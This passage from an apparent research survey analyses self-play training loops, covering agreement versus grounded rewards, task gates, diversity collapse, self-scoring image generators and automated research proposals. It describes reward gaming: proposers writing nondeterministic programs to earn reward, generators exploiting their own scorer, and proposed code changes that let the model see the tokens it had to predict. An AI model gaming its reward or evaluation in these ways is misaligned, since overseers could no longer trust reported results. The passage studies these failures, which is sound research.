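This reward penalises variety in the solver's answers. If pⱼ is the share of the group that gives answer j, the group's average reward is Σ pⱼ². One divided by that sum is an effective number of different answers, 1.6 in the example, and the reward is highest when this number is 1. Penalising variety is harmless when a question has one right answer and the model usually finds it. The gate can't check whether the solver has found that answer, but it does remove programs that have no stable answer. According to Pu and colleagues, agreement is especially easy to reach on those programs, so the worst tasks can get the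 highest rewards.

### Programs without a definite output

A grounded solver gets no reward for agreeing on a mistake, so something else must explain its collapse. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on details such as Python's internal ordering or how decimals are displayed.

For example, a program might put the words "red", "green" and "blue" into a set, turn the set into a list and print it. Python can order the list differently each time the program runs. If all six orders are equally likely, even the best possible solver matches the recorded output only one time in six. The proposer's average reward for this task is then 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83, compared with 0.5 for a sound task that the solver gets right half the time. Training therefore leads the proposer to write more of these programs, and they fill the pool. Running the program twice would reveal the problem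 five times out of six.

In this situation the reward still comes from outside the model, but it contains little information about whether the solver understood the task. The paper also doesn't explain what it used as the answer key when an admitted program crashed. So the failure of the fully grounded run shows that grounded rewards need tasks with a definite answer, not that they don't work in general.

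The artificial language supports this reading. Its interpreter always evaluates a valid expression to the same integer, so the key is never arbitrary, and the grounded solvers stayed roughly at their starting accuracy without a gate. Pu and colleagues call the gate redundant here. It does seem redundant for preventing collapse, but less clearly so for learning, since the fully grounded run scored 0.61 with the gate and 0.50 without it. The gate in this language also rejects any expression that fails on any of 25 test inputs, such as one that divides by y when y can be zero.

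### A grounded proposer with an intrinsic solver

Both ungated Python runs with intrinsic solvers ended near zero, but the run with the grounded proposer reached that point sooner. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a proposer with access to Python's answers writes cleaner, better-structured programs, and that these lead the solver to settle on a shared wrong answer more quickly.

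The reward formulas suggest another possible explanation. When all the solver's attempts give the same wrong answer, none matches Python's output, so a grounded proposer earns the full reward of 1. Training then steers the proposer toward such tasks, and the solver's own reward doesn't correct its mistakes on them. An intrinsic proposer shares the solver's weights, so its answer key may contain the same wrong output, in which case the attempts match the key and the proposer earns a reward of 0.

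The evidence for the paradox is weak. It rests on the speed of one pair of Python runs, and the final scores in the artificial language are evidence against it, with 0.38 for the grounded proposer and 0.18 for the intrinsic one. With the gate on, combining a grounded proposer with an intrinsic solver worked well.

### Letting some invalid programs through

The team then replaced the on-off gate with an adjustable one that admits every valid program and a fraction ε of the invalid ones. Both roles had intrinsic rewards in these runs.

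Accuracy on output prediction was 0.674 with no leakage, 0.668 at 5%, 0.651 at 20% and 0.004 at 40%. An average over several kinds of test would have hidden this collapse, because at 40% leakage that average was still 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. The problem appeared earliest in the training data, where the gap between agreement and true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44 at only 5% leakage, although the test score barely moved.

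These percentages are the share of invalid programs that the filter admits. If half of all proposed programs are invalid, invalid tasks make up 17% of the pool at a 20% leak and 29% at a 40% leak. A theorem about noisy answer checking on fixed tasks would put the breaking point much later, when the checker is no better than chance. Pu and colleagues suggest that a loop breaks sooner because the admitted tasks also affect what the proposer writes next.

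Invalid tasks seem to do more harm late in training. When the gate was strict for 150 steps and then allowed 5% leakage, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict. The run with 5% leakage from the start ended at about 0.67. Chance differences between runs could explain this. Valid new tasks may also have become scarce by step 150, so that a few invalid ones made up more of what the solver practised on.

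### When almost no proposals qualify

New tasks did become scarce. Late in the gated run with intrinsic rewards, only about 0.7% of the 128 proposals per step qualified for training. This gave the solver roughly one new task per step, though it practises on eight tasks per step. The fully grounded run learned quickly for 160 steps, improved more slowly until about step 440 by replaying old tasks, and then stagnated.

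Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer's "finite capacity to generate novel problems", but they measured eligibility, not novelty. They say the main limit on eligibility was whether a task's difficulty suited the solver, although their formal definition of the gate doesn't include this condition. The leak experiment supports their claim about difficulty. If most of the rejected programs had been invalid, admitting a fifth of the invalid ones would have raised the eligible share from under 1% to about 20%, but the share stayed flat.

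So by the late stage, the loop had nearly run out of tasks at a useful difficulty. That can happen with or without a loss of semantic diversity. Once the solver has mastered them, a hundred completely different exercises would fail to qualify, just as a hundred rewordings of one exercise would. Eligibility can also rise because the solver is failing, as in the collapsed runs, where it found more of the tasks difficult.

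The solver was still getting about a third of the test programs wrong, so it had more to learn about Python, yet the proposer rarely wrote suitable tasks. This hints that the proposer's range was narrow. A Vendi score for all the proposals, including the rejected ones, would help show whether it was. A falling score would mean the proposer was repeating itself, while a level one would mean its proposals were still varied but rarely suitable. In either case, the loop produced more data without giving the solver more to learn, a result that *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* describes.

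Loosening the gate didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks. Fresh documents, as in SPADE, can also provide new material.

### Agreement rewards on sound problems

Pu and colleagues claim that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable, even with an intrinsic reward. Studies of majority voting on human-written problems give reason to doubt this, because training still collapses even though nearly all of those problems have definite answers.

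In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to match the majority of its own 32 answers. On a set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy at first rose as quickly as it did when the model was trained on the true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. Its token entropy was very high even though its answers had almost no variety.

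*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the narrowing of answers on a single problem to the same exponential tilt that makes a proposer drift toward well-rewarded tasks. If each round reaches the best policy with β = 1, the probability of a majority answer rises from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, whether the answer is right or wrong. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

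They also tried five kinds of intrinsic reward with many settings. Nearly all the runs eventually declined, and even the most stable collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps. Steps in the two studies aren't equivalent, but the gate may have only delayed a collapse that would have appeared in a longer run.

The number of problems made a surprising difference. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more collapsed. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, accounts for this with a simplified model in which each problem has two possible answers. The model's preference on problem i is

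zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is a habit common to all problems, and λ is the strength of the habit's influence. The habit might be a leaning toward small whole numbers. With N problems, each uᵢ learns from 1/N of the training signal, while v learns from all of it. Adding problems means that each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, which gives the habit more time to take over. In Ding's simulations, this happens above about

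N = 2.6 / (λ²G)

problems, where G is larger when the model starts out less certain. If λ is 0.1 and the model initially gives its preferred answers a probability of 62%, G is about 0.51 and the threshold is about 510.

Ding tested the idea on a small Transformer that learned to compare sums of digits. Removing the common direction prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across problems also stopped the network from always giving the same answer, but its accuracy still fell to chance.

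A self-improving loop keeps adding problems, which puts it at the risky end of Ding's model. Pool size may also explain some of the damage in Pu and colleagues' experiment, because turning off the gate let in more tasks as well as worse ones. Comparing gated and ungated pools of the same size would show how much of the damage came from lower task quality.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why majority voting works as well as it does early on. They computed the updates that majority votes and true answers would produce from the same responses. On five models, the expected updates pointed in the same direction to within measurement error. A wrong label pushes the model in the wrong direction, but the errors from hundreds of unrelated wrong labels point in different directions and largely cancel out.

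Label errors that share a cause don't cancel out the way random ones do. When the team flipped 30% of the true labels at random, the direction of the update didn't change. When they flipped 20% according to the length of the response, the cosine between the original and new update directions fell from 1 to 0.29. Their training comparison ended after only 20 steps, before the kind of collapse that the longer studies found. By then, the majority answer of the model trained on true answers was already right on 84.5% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 77.2% for the model trained on votes.

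These results are compatible if voting works while a model's mistakes are unrelated and fails once the model often repeats the same mistake. If so, Pu and colleagues' gate could help by removing tasks that tend to produce the same wrong answer, such as an error message or an empty output, although they don't test this explanation.

Even a small amount of outside checking can help a lot. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of unreliable rewards, reports that checking majority answers with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, did about as well as training on the true answers, with benchmark averages of 35.40 and 35.56 in one case. In another study it covers, adding true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random.

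Some methods have avoided collapse without labels, at least for the length of their runs. Shafayat and colleagues kept training stable by taking majority votes from a fixed copy of the original model, and EVOL-RL did so with a novelty reward and other changes. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a method that masks the outcome raised a small model's accuracy from 53.0% to 64.4%, and accuracy was still 63.7% at the last checkpoint. Replacing votes with a separate model's scores for the reasoning was much worse, and every such run collapsed within 40 steps.

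### A Guide that scores relevance

Formal mathematics avoids both failures in Pu and colleagues' ungated runs. Lean accepts or rejects each proof, so a solver can't earn reward by agreeing with itself, and no problem has an arbitrary answer. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that a proposer can degenerate even in this setting.

Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, tries to solve a fixed set of 3,323 theorems. For each theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer (which the paper calls the Conjecturer) reads it and writes a related but easier problem. A third role, the Guide, scores the new problem for how relevant it is to the theorem and how cleanly it is stated. All three roles start from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the Guide doesn't change during the loop. The proposer's reward is

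R = R_solve × R_guide

R_solve is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate over eight attempts, but it is zero if the solver never succeeds or if s is among the highest 30% in the batch. A problem that the solver proves twice in eight attempts has an R_solve of 0.75. Its reward is about 0.68 with a Guide score of 0.9 and 0.15 with a score of 0.2.

Without the Guide's score, over 80% of the proposer's problems eventually had conclusions joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. The conclusions also became nearly ten times as long. A statement such as "n² is at least 0, or n is prime, or n + 1 is even" is true if any part is true, so a long one can be awkward to prove without teaching much mathematics. The change began only after about 4 million model outputs, so a shorter experiment could easily have missed it.

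The tasks narrowed here even though the reward was fully grounded and the tasks were valid and solvable. The solver had more usable practice problems than it did with the Guide. But counting conclusions with "or" measures the form of the problems, and a problem about triangles can have the same form as one about prime numbers. The proposer was still reading thousands of different theorems, so the subjects of its problems may have stayed varied.

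That may be why the damage was limited. From fitted curves, the team estimated that the full system would eventually solve 67.1% of the theorems and the version without the Guide 65.5%. This 1.6-point gap is only slightly above the 1.1 points below which they treat differences with caution. When they also removed the unsolved theorems from the proposer's prompt, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. Input grounding therefore seems to have contributed more than the Guide.

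Leaving the proposer untrained avoided the long chains of "or", but it didn't work as well as training the proposer, even when that training didn't use the Guide. The solver soon mastered the fixed range of problems and had little left to practise on.

The Guide scores each problem without comparing it to the others, so it doesn't reward variety directly. The variety comes from the list of unsolved theorems. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, looked for flaws in the problems and instructed the Guide to penalise them. A proposer could still find a flaw they missed, and they expect the hardest problems to require a Guide that learns too. *GASP*, a similar system for programming, uses difficult real questions to give the proposer a goal.

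Bailey and colleagues found that a loop can also stall because the solver becomes too predictable. When they trained the solver with CISPO, which compares outputs within a group as GRPO does, its token entropy collapsed. The solver then made nearly the same attempt at a problem every time, so it solved most problems either always or never. The proposer gets no reward for either kind, so it stopped learning. Something similar could explain why so few proposals qualified late in Pu and colleagues' runs. If their solver had become that predictable, even a very diverse set of tasks would have contained few of intermediate difficulty.

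## Rewards computed from images: one generator that widens and one that misleads itself

Rewards from Python and Lean depend on whether an answer is right, so a new kind of problem earns the same reward as the hundredth copy of an old one. A grounded reward doesn't have to work that way. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) trained a model to describe photographs and rewarded descriptions that distinguished one photograph from the others. The range of concepts in the descriptions grew during training.

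### Sixteen descriptions of each photograph

The generator is Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter model that takes both images and text as input. It trains on 1,300 unlabelled nature photographs. Each of the ten rounds has four steps:

1. The generator writes 16 descriptions of every photograph, each a list of visual features such as "olive-green body, dark wing bars". A high sampling temperature makes the 16 more varied.
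2. A separate model, CLIP, scores each description. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors in the same space, so that a photograph lies close to a caption that fits it.
3. The 16 descriptions of a photograph form 120 possible pairs. The 16 pairs with the widest score gaps become training examples.
4. The generator trains on these pairs with DPO, with the previous round's generator as the reference model.

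The score of a description c for its source photograph x is

R(c, x) = log [ exp(t · vₓ/τ) / Σ exp(t · v/τ) ]

where t is the description's vector, vₓ is the photograph's vector, τ is a temperature of 0.07, and the sum runs over the vectors v of all 1,300 photographs.

The photographs and CLIP are both outside the trained model, and CLIP's weights never change. The generator also has the photograph in its prompt, so S²COPE combines input grounding with a grounded reward. Nobody supplies category names or ratings, but human captions have an indirect influence because CLIP was trained on captioned images. The pairing rule is the only admission gate.

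### Why a generic description earns little

The score is the log of the probability that CLIP assigns to the correct photograph given only the description. A phrase like "natural lighting" may fit its source photograph, but it also fits most of the others.

In these invented examples, a description has a similarity of 0.30 to every photograph it fits and 0.15 to the rest:

| Description | Photographs it fits | Probability of the right one | Score |
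|---|---|---|---|
| Natural lighting | 1,300 | 0.08% | −7.17 |
| Small bird | 300 | 0.24% | −6.03 |
| Olive-green body, dark wing bars | 10 | 0.62% | −5.08 |
| A description that fits only its source | 1 | 0.65% | −5.03 |

The reward for becoming more specific is large at first and then almost disappears. The last step here adds only 0.05 because the 1,299 poorly matching photographs together outweigh the few good matches.

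The formula also sets a minimum level of variety. If X is a photograph drawn at random, C is its description, and R̄ is the average score, then

H(C) ≥ I(C; X) ≥ log 1,300 + R̄

The first inequality holds because descriptions can't carry more information about the photographs than their own entropy. The second holds because no guesser, including CLIP, can extract more information from a description than it contains. Taking exponentials of both sides shows that the effective number of different descriptions is at least 1,300 × exp(R̄). A generator that wrote the same description for every photograph could therefore average no more than −7.17. An average score of −6.03 requires about three different descriptions, and −5.08 requires about eight. Rewording a description helps meet this minimum only if it also changes the CLIP vector.

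R-Zero's uncertainty reward has no such minimum. But S²COPE's minimum applies only across photographs, so its generator could describe a particular bird with the same sentence every time and still score well.

### More distinct concepts, round by round

In an appendix, Xiang and colleagues plot the number of unique concepts at each iteration and the share of all concepts that are unique, both before and after using CLIP to remove near-duplicates. The untrained generator produced a highly repetitive pool. All four measures then rose and levelled off, with no later collapse. The results appear only as a graph, without exact values for each iteration.

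The rise in the shares is more informative than the rise in the counts. Longer lists would contain more unique concepts even from a repetitive generator, but the unique share would normally fall.

Neither pair of measures is ideal. Counting unique phrases measures wording rather than meaning, and removing near-duplicates with CLIP relies on the same model as the reward. Some of R-Diverse's measures had this second weakness too.

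The photographs alone don't explain the increase, because the untrained generator had the same photographs in its prompt and still produced many repeated, generic concepts. Training changed what the generator wrote about the photographs. The set stayed the same in every round, so the generator couldn't drop a difficult subject as a proposer can.

### Removing parts of the reward

Xiang and colleagues separately tested the two parts of the score, a reward for matching the source photograph and a penalty for matching the others. Without the penalty, "natural lighting" could receive as high a score as a description of a bird's plumage. The paper reports that the version without the penalty produced generic concepts and that its classification accuracy levelled off below the full system's.

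This is only partial evidence that comparing photographs widened the range, because the ablation results include accuracy but no count of unique concepts.

Removing the reward for matching the source was much worse, and accuracy collapsed. With only the penalty left, a description scores highest when it fits no photograph. In Kong and colleagues' work, conversations degenerated into nonsense under a similar reward.

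A third version, which compared the descriptions of different photographs with each other instead of with the photographs, was also less accurate than the full system. Differences between texts were a less useful signal than whether a text fitted one image better than another.

To measure accuracy, the team collected the generator's concepts into a fixed list, represented each image by its CLIP similarity to every concept, and trained a simple classifier on those similarities. Across eight datasets, from birds to galaxies and CT scans, training the generator raised accuracy by an average of 14.6 points. Some of that gain could come from a longer list of concepts, since each concept gives the classifier another input.

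Human preferences provide a check that doesn't depend on CLIP. On 39 images, human evaluators preferred the trained generator's concepts to the untrained one's 96% of the time. Their instructions were to treat background details as low quality, which probably favoured the trained generator.

A larger vocabulary can include artefacts that distinguish images, as well as the concepts a doctor would want. On photographs of skin lesions, the trained generator picked out coloured calibration patches, which often appear beside benign lesions. Identifying the patches was useful, because removing the training images that contained them reduced the errors that patches caused on malignant lesions from 74.9% to 59.9%.

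### An image generator that scores itself

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, examined a loop with much less outside information. A unified visual generator is a single model that can both make and assess images. Developers can use its assessments as a reward without rendering the images or running a second model, but this reward is intrinsic, like the majority votes that led text models to agree on wrong answers.

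The main experiments used Scale-RAE, a model with about 3.9 billion parameters. At each of 2,000 steps, it made 12 images for a caption, scored them and updated itself with a form of GRPO. The captions came from an existing collection, so the range of requested subjects couldn't shrink.

Chen and Pan compared two kinds of score. The semantic score is the model's logit for "Yes" when asked whether an image matches its caption. The denoising score measures how accurately the model recovers an image partly obscured by noise.

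They computed each score in two ways. In the shared version, the scorer used the same weights as the generator, so each update to the generator also changed the scorer. In the frozen version, the scorer kept its original weights. This made four settings, each with five training runs.

The outside panel consisted of HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, three other models that predict which images people will prefer. Their weights never changed. Chen and Pan standardised each model's scores on images from the untrained generator and then averaged the three. In these four settings, they used the panel to measure the results and not to compute the reward.

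They also tested the generators on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain what the prompt requests. Diversity in the table is the variety among images made for the same prompt, with the untrained generator set to 1:

| Score used as reward | Scorer's weights | Diversity | Change in GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Shared | 0.85 | −9.4 points |
| Semantic | Frozen | 0.91 | −7.6 points |
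| Denoising | Shared | 0.56 | −0.2 points |
| Denoising | Frozen | 0.61 | −0.3 points |

With the shared semantic scorer, the generator's own score rose by 3.79, while the panel's fell by an average of 1.24 standard deviations per model. Diversity stayed at 85% of its starting level. The denoising runs lost about 40% of their diversity, but the change in their GenEval score was too small to distinguish from noise.

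### Varied mistakes and repetitive successes

If a generator given the caption "a white truck" produces twelve very different pictures of vans, a diversity score won't detect the error. An accuracy score likewise won't detect the lack of variety in twelve near-copies of one good picture of a white truck.

The mistakes in the semantic runs were of the first kind. In one example, a white truck became a van. In another, a cat that should have been looking out of a window turned toward the viewer. The images were otherwise coherent.

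Human raters saw the same problem. When they had a preference, they judged the untrained generator's images more faithful to the prompt than the frozen-scorer version's 68% of the time, and more faithful than the shared-scorer version's 74% of the time. They showed no clear preference on rendering quality, and in more than 80% of comparisons they saw no distortion in either image. Wrong actions, poses and spatial relations were among the most common faults.

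When the scorer shared weights with the generator, training damaged the scorer. On a fixed set of good and bad images, its chance of ranking the good one higher fell from 81% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Freezing the scorer prevents this damage, but the generator can still find images that the scorer overrates. On newly generated images, the rank correlation between the frozen scorer and the panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training.

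This warrants some caution about S²COPE, which also relies on a frozen scorer. CLIP's scores were useful for ten rounds, but they could become less reliable if the descriptions moved far from the captions CLIP was trained on.

Chen and Pan used the denoising runs as a control and don't analyse why diversity fell. One possible reason is that the model recovers familiar-looking images more easily, so the reward favours the most predictable picture for each caption and the exponential tilt shifts the generator towards it. Consistent with this, the images in these runs were more typical of the untrained generator's output than those in the semantic runs.

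The diversity figures show that the semantic runs avoided a visual collapse, but they don't show how many different ideas the images still expressed. They cover only images made for the same caption, and the paper doesn't give a formula for the differences between them. Twelve images could vary in colour and camera angle while all making the same semantic mistake.

### Outside scores for one image in sixteen

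Chen and Pan tried to correct the reward with a KL penalty, but the penalty limited both useful learning and harmful drift. With no penalty, the generator's own score rose by 3.89 and the panel's fell by 1.19. With the strongest penalty, the generator's own score rose by 0.69 and the panel's fell by 0.07. No setting met their targets for both learning and quality.

A small amount of outside scoring worked better. The team let the scorer change for 250 steps, then froze it and replaced its scores on some images with the panel's:

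| Images scored by the panel | Change in the panel's score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.54 |
| 1 in 64 | −0.36 |
| 1 in 16 | −0.03 |
| 1 in 4 | +0.14 |

With outside scores for one image in 16, Scale-RAE's GenEval score rose from 0.495 before training to 0.544. Without outside scores, it fell to 0.449. A fuller version of the method, which also scored partly noised images and chose which ones to send to the panel, reached 0.602. Show-o2, a generator with a different architecture, also got worse without outside scores and improved with them.

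More outside scoring wasn't always better. When the panel's scores replaced the generator's own for every image, the panel's score rose by 1.39, but GenEval reached only 0.515. The generator had become better at raising the panel's score than at following the prompt. An outside reward can therefore be overoptimised too, and detecting this still requires a separate test.

The paper doesn't report diversity for the runs with panel scores. Those runs show that a little outside information can correct an intrinsic reward, but the panel scores each image separately, so its scores don't directly reward a group of images for differing from one another.

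## Rewards from running experiments: research ideas that converge

A grounded reward can also come from running the experiments that a model proposes. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way. The model proposes changes to a recipe for training language models, an automated system writes the code and runs the experiment, and the measured result becomes the reward. The proposals still converged, even though this reward is about as well grounded as a reward for ideas can be.

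### Two tasks, one prompt each

The pre-training task starts from nanoGPT, a compact public program that trains a small language model from scratch. Each experiment trains a model with 124 million parameters for 25 minutes on eight GPUs. The reward is 1 divided by the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. The original program reaches a loss of 3.255, which would give a reward of 0.307.

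The post-training task starts from a program that uses GRPO to teach mathematics to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The reward is the best validation accuracy within a fixed training time, and the original program reaches 48.0%. (GRPO therefore appears twice in this experiment. The proposals try to improve on it, and it also trains the model that writes them.)

To test an idea, a language model drafts ten code changes in parallel, with up to two chances to repair any that don't fit the original program. The first one that fits runs on the GPUs. If the run fails, the idea earns zero. Early in development, some ideas changed the attention of the model being tested so that it could see the tokens it had to predict. To prevent this, the team locked the evaluation settings and made the final test reveal one token at a time.

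Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, proposes the ideas. Each task has a single prompt, which contains the original code and a request to improve it. GRPO compares ideas in groups of 256 in the post-training task and 128 in the pre-training task, where one group occupies 1,024 GPUs.

The code in the prompt is a form of input grounding, but it never changes, so every idea for a task competes directly with every other.

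### A higher average and no better best

| Task | Average reward at the start | Average reward later | Training epochs | Best reward in each epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | 0.253 | 0.343 | 40 | No upward trend |
| Pre-training | 0.194 | 0.246 | 68 | No upward trend |

Si and colleagues argue that the last column matters more, because a research programme needs one breakthrough more than it needs many safe ideas.

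Fewer failed runs could explain most of the rise in average reward. The paper reports that average validation loss in the pre-training task fell from 5.150 to 4.066, but those figures are the reciprocals of the average rewards, which count every failure as zero. If every completed run had only matched the original program, a rise in the completion rate from 63% to 80% would produce the same improvement. For the post-training task, the equivalent rise is from 53% to 71%. The real rates may have been higher, because completed ideas often do worse than the original program.

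Two ideas grew from 51 of the 128 pre-training proposals at the start to 119 of 128 at epoch 68. One replaces RMSNorm, a method of rescaling the signals inside a network, with a similar method called LayerNorm. The other averages the model's weights over several recent checkpoints. Even if the other nine proposals were all different, the effective number of ideas in the final batch was below three. This measure counts versions of the same idea as identical and gives less weight to rare ideas.

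The odds of the model proposing one of these two ideas rose about twentyfold, or roughly 4.5% per epoch. Its proposals were already narrow at the start, when the same two ideas made up 40% of them.

Si and colleagues found the two ideas by reading the proposals. They don't give such a count for the post-training task or report a general measure of semantic diversity. But when two ideas make up 93% of a batch, a more refined measure probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

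The model's reasoning before each proposal also became much shorter in both tasks, while the proposals stayed about the same length. In the first 20 epochs, the ideas with the longest reasoning consistently failed more often than those with the shortest. Si and colleagues suggest that long reasoning tends to produce complicated ideas, which are harder to implement, so training favours short reasoning. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is only a correlation.

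### Why a reliable idea beats a better one

Suppose an easy idea runs successfully 90% of the time and then scores 0.50, while a harder idea runs 30% of the time and scores 0.65. The easy idea has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45, and the hard one has 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. The order reverses if a researcher can try an idea several times and keep only the best result:

| Attempts | Expected best score, easy idea | Expected best score, hard idea |
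|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.494 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.541 |
| 16 | 0.500 | 0.648 |

GRPO trains for the first row, even when it samples 256 ideas at once. If half the proposals use the easy idea and half use the hard one, the average reward is about 0.32. When the hard idea succeeds, it scores 0.33 above that average, a larger margin than the easy idea ever gets. But seven in ten hard proposals score 0.32 below the average, so on balance training makes the hard idea less likely.

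The pre-training reward favors safe ideas even more. The best idea from the paper's separate search experiments reached a loss of 3.141, which earns a reward of 0.318. An idea that changes nothing important and matches the original program earns 0.307. Producing code that works therefore adds about 27 times as much reward as improving from the original result to the best one. An idea as good as the best one has to run at least 96% as often as a harmless change to earn as much on average.

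Training can reinforce ideas that make the recipe worse. A change that raises the loss from 3.255 to 4.0 receives a reward of 0.25, which is above the group average throughout the reported run because so many other proposals receive zero.

The reward also depends on which model writes the code. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own ideas for the post-training task, 84% ran successfully, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas. A low reward can therefore mean either that an idea is bad or that the system couldn't implement it.

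So the remedy could be a better objective or a better implementer. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) used these results to test how models choose the next research direction. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to fix the learning objective, while GPT-OSS 120B chose to improve the implementer, which the test counted as correct. In the example above, if the hard idea ran more than 69% of the time, it would earn more than the easy one. Training would then favour the hard idea in the same way it now favours the easy one. A better implementer can therefore change which idea training favours without keeping the others in use.

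### Three remedies that didn't help

Si and colleagues tried three changes on the post-training task and stopped each run early when they saw no clear gain.

The first method added randomly chosen ideas from the previous epoch, and their experimental results, to the prompt. This varied the prompt but introduced no new subjects, because the ideas came from the model itself. Reward did not improve significantly in the early epochs.

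The second added a bonus of up to 0.3 for longer outputs. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward didn't rise. The average accuracy reward started at only 0.253, so the bonus was large enough to compete with it. Short reasoning may be a symptom of the preference for easy ideas, in which case making the model write more wouldn't remove that preference.

The third remedy subtracted a penalty from the reward for sharing words with ideas from the previous epoch. Similarity stayed level and accuracy generally rose, but not markedly more than in the main run. A model could avoid this penalty by rewording an old idea, as with R-Zero's repetition penalty, so these short runs are only weak evidence against diversity rewards that compare meanings.

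### More accurate scores, fewer kinds of method

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *REI* that better measurements increased the convergence, whereas they should reduce it if noise or errors in the reward were the cause. They used the histories of code repositories to train models to propose engineering changes. The reward came from a verifier, a model that predicts how useful a change will be from past successes and failures.

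They compared three verifiers by how often each correctly ranked two ideas by the gains they had produced:

| Verifier's ranking accuracy | Share of proposals from the commonest method family |
|---|---|
| 55% | 49.1% |
| 67% | 58.8% |
| 83% | 62.5% |

A noisy verifier often scores the wrong idea higher, which partly hides the advantage of the best-scoring family. An accurate verifier rewards that family more consistently, so the exponential tilt acts on a clearer difference. The comparison covers only three verifiers, all of which predicted results instead of measuring them. Still, it is the most direct evidence here that making a reward more accurate can speed up the loss of diversity.

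The narrowing was also hard to see in the wording. In one training run, word-level measures changed by 2% to 8%, while measures based on method families changed by 18% to 29%. Giving the families more equal shares of the training data left the collapse largely unchanged.

Zou and colleagues' remedy, SPOD, labels each idea with its method family and corrects for the family's usual reward. If R is an idea's reward, the corrected reward is

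R′ = R − β s (μ_c − μ̄)/σ

where μ_c is the average reward of family c in a reference set, μ̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those family averages, s is the standard deviation of rewards in the current group, and β sets the strength. Suppose two families average 0.6 and 0.4, and s is 0.1. With β = 0.5, the correction halves the gap between them, and with β = 1 it removes the gap. A larger β would give the weaker family the advantage. The best idea from each family in a group keeps its original reward, so the correction falls on the weaker variants.

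The team tested this on a benchmark built from the record of successful nanoGPT improvements, with eight proposals per case:

| Training | Distinct families in eight ideas | Share of the top family | Cases where an idea matched a recorded family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3.68 | 42% | 78% |
| GRPO | 3.00 | 62% | 70% |
| SPOD | 3.79 | 34% | 91% |

SPOD kept roughly the variety that the model had before reinforcement learning and improved its choice of families. These scores don't show whether the ideas worked, because nobody ran them. In a separate test, the team implemented and ran the proposals on a commercial recommender system. With SPOD, the chance that at least one of the top three ideas helped rose from 79% to 83%, while the chance that the top idea helped rose only from 68% to 69%. We would expect this pattern if the main benefit were variety, but the differences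 are small.

*Scientist World* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for GRPO. It turns 1,000 published papers into runnable research tasks and uses records of earlier attempts to train an 8-billion-parameter model to propose ideas. A fixed, much stronger model implements the ideas on tasks from ten papers that weren't used in training. On a scale where zero means matching the paper's own method, the median idea scored 41 before training, 84 after supervised fine-tuning and 106 after GRPO.

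The GRPO stage used 1,500 ideas that already had scores, so the model's growing preferences couldn't change which ideas it trained on. It also covered many tasks, so ideas for one paper didn't compete with ideas for another. Either difference could have limited the narrowing, but the reported median and mean don't show whether the best ideas improved or whether the proposals stayed varied.

### Evolutionary search on the same tasks

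Si and colleagues also tried evolutionary search, which doesn't change the model's weights. The system stores every idea with its result and uses that record to write new prompts. In the first round, the model proposes a full batch of new ideas. After that, it is prompted either to combine the strengths of ideas that beat the original program or to propose something completely different from a random sample of past ideas. The prompts are evenly split between the two types at first, then shift toward combining successful ideas.

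A failed run uses up one experiment in the search, but it doesn't change the model's weights to make similar ideas less likely. Only ideas that beat the original program qualify for recombination, so a mediocre idea doesn't benefit when the ideas around it fail. The best result stays in the record even if the model never proposes it again.

Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy in the post-training task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student achieved in a Stanford course that set the same problem. In the pre-training task, it cut the time needed to reach a loss of 3.28 from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, while the best human entry on the public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes.

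The search tested 500 ideas per model in the first task and 800 in the second, compared with roughly 10,000 and 9,000 in the reinforcement-learning runs. But it used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all much stronger than Qwen3-30B, and each implemented its own ideas, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the method. Running the same search with Qwen3-30B and the same implementer as in the reinforcement-learning runs would help isolate the method's effect.

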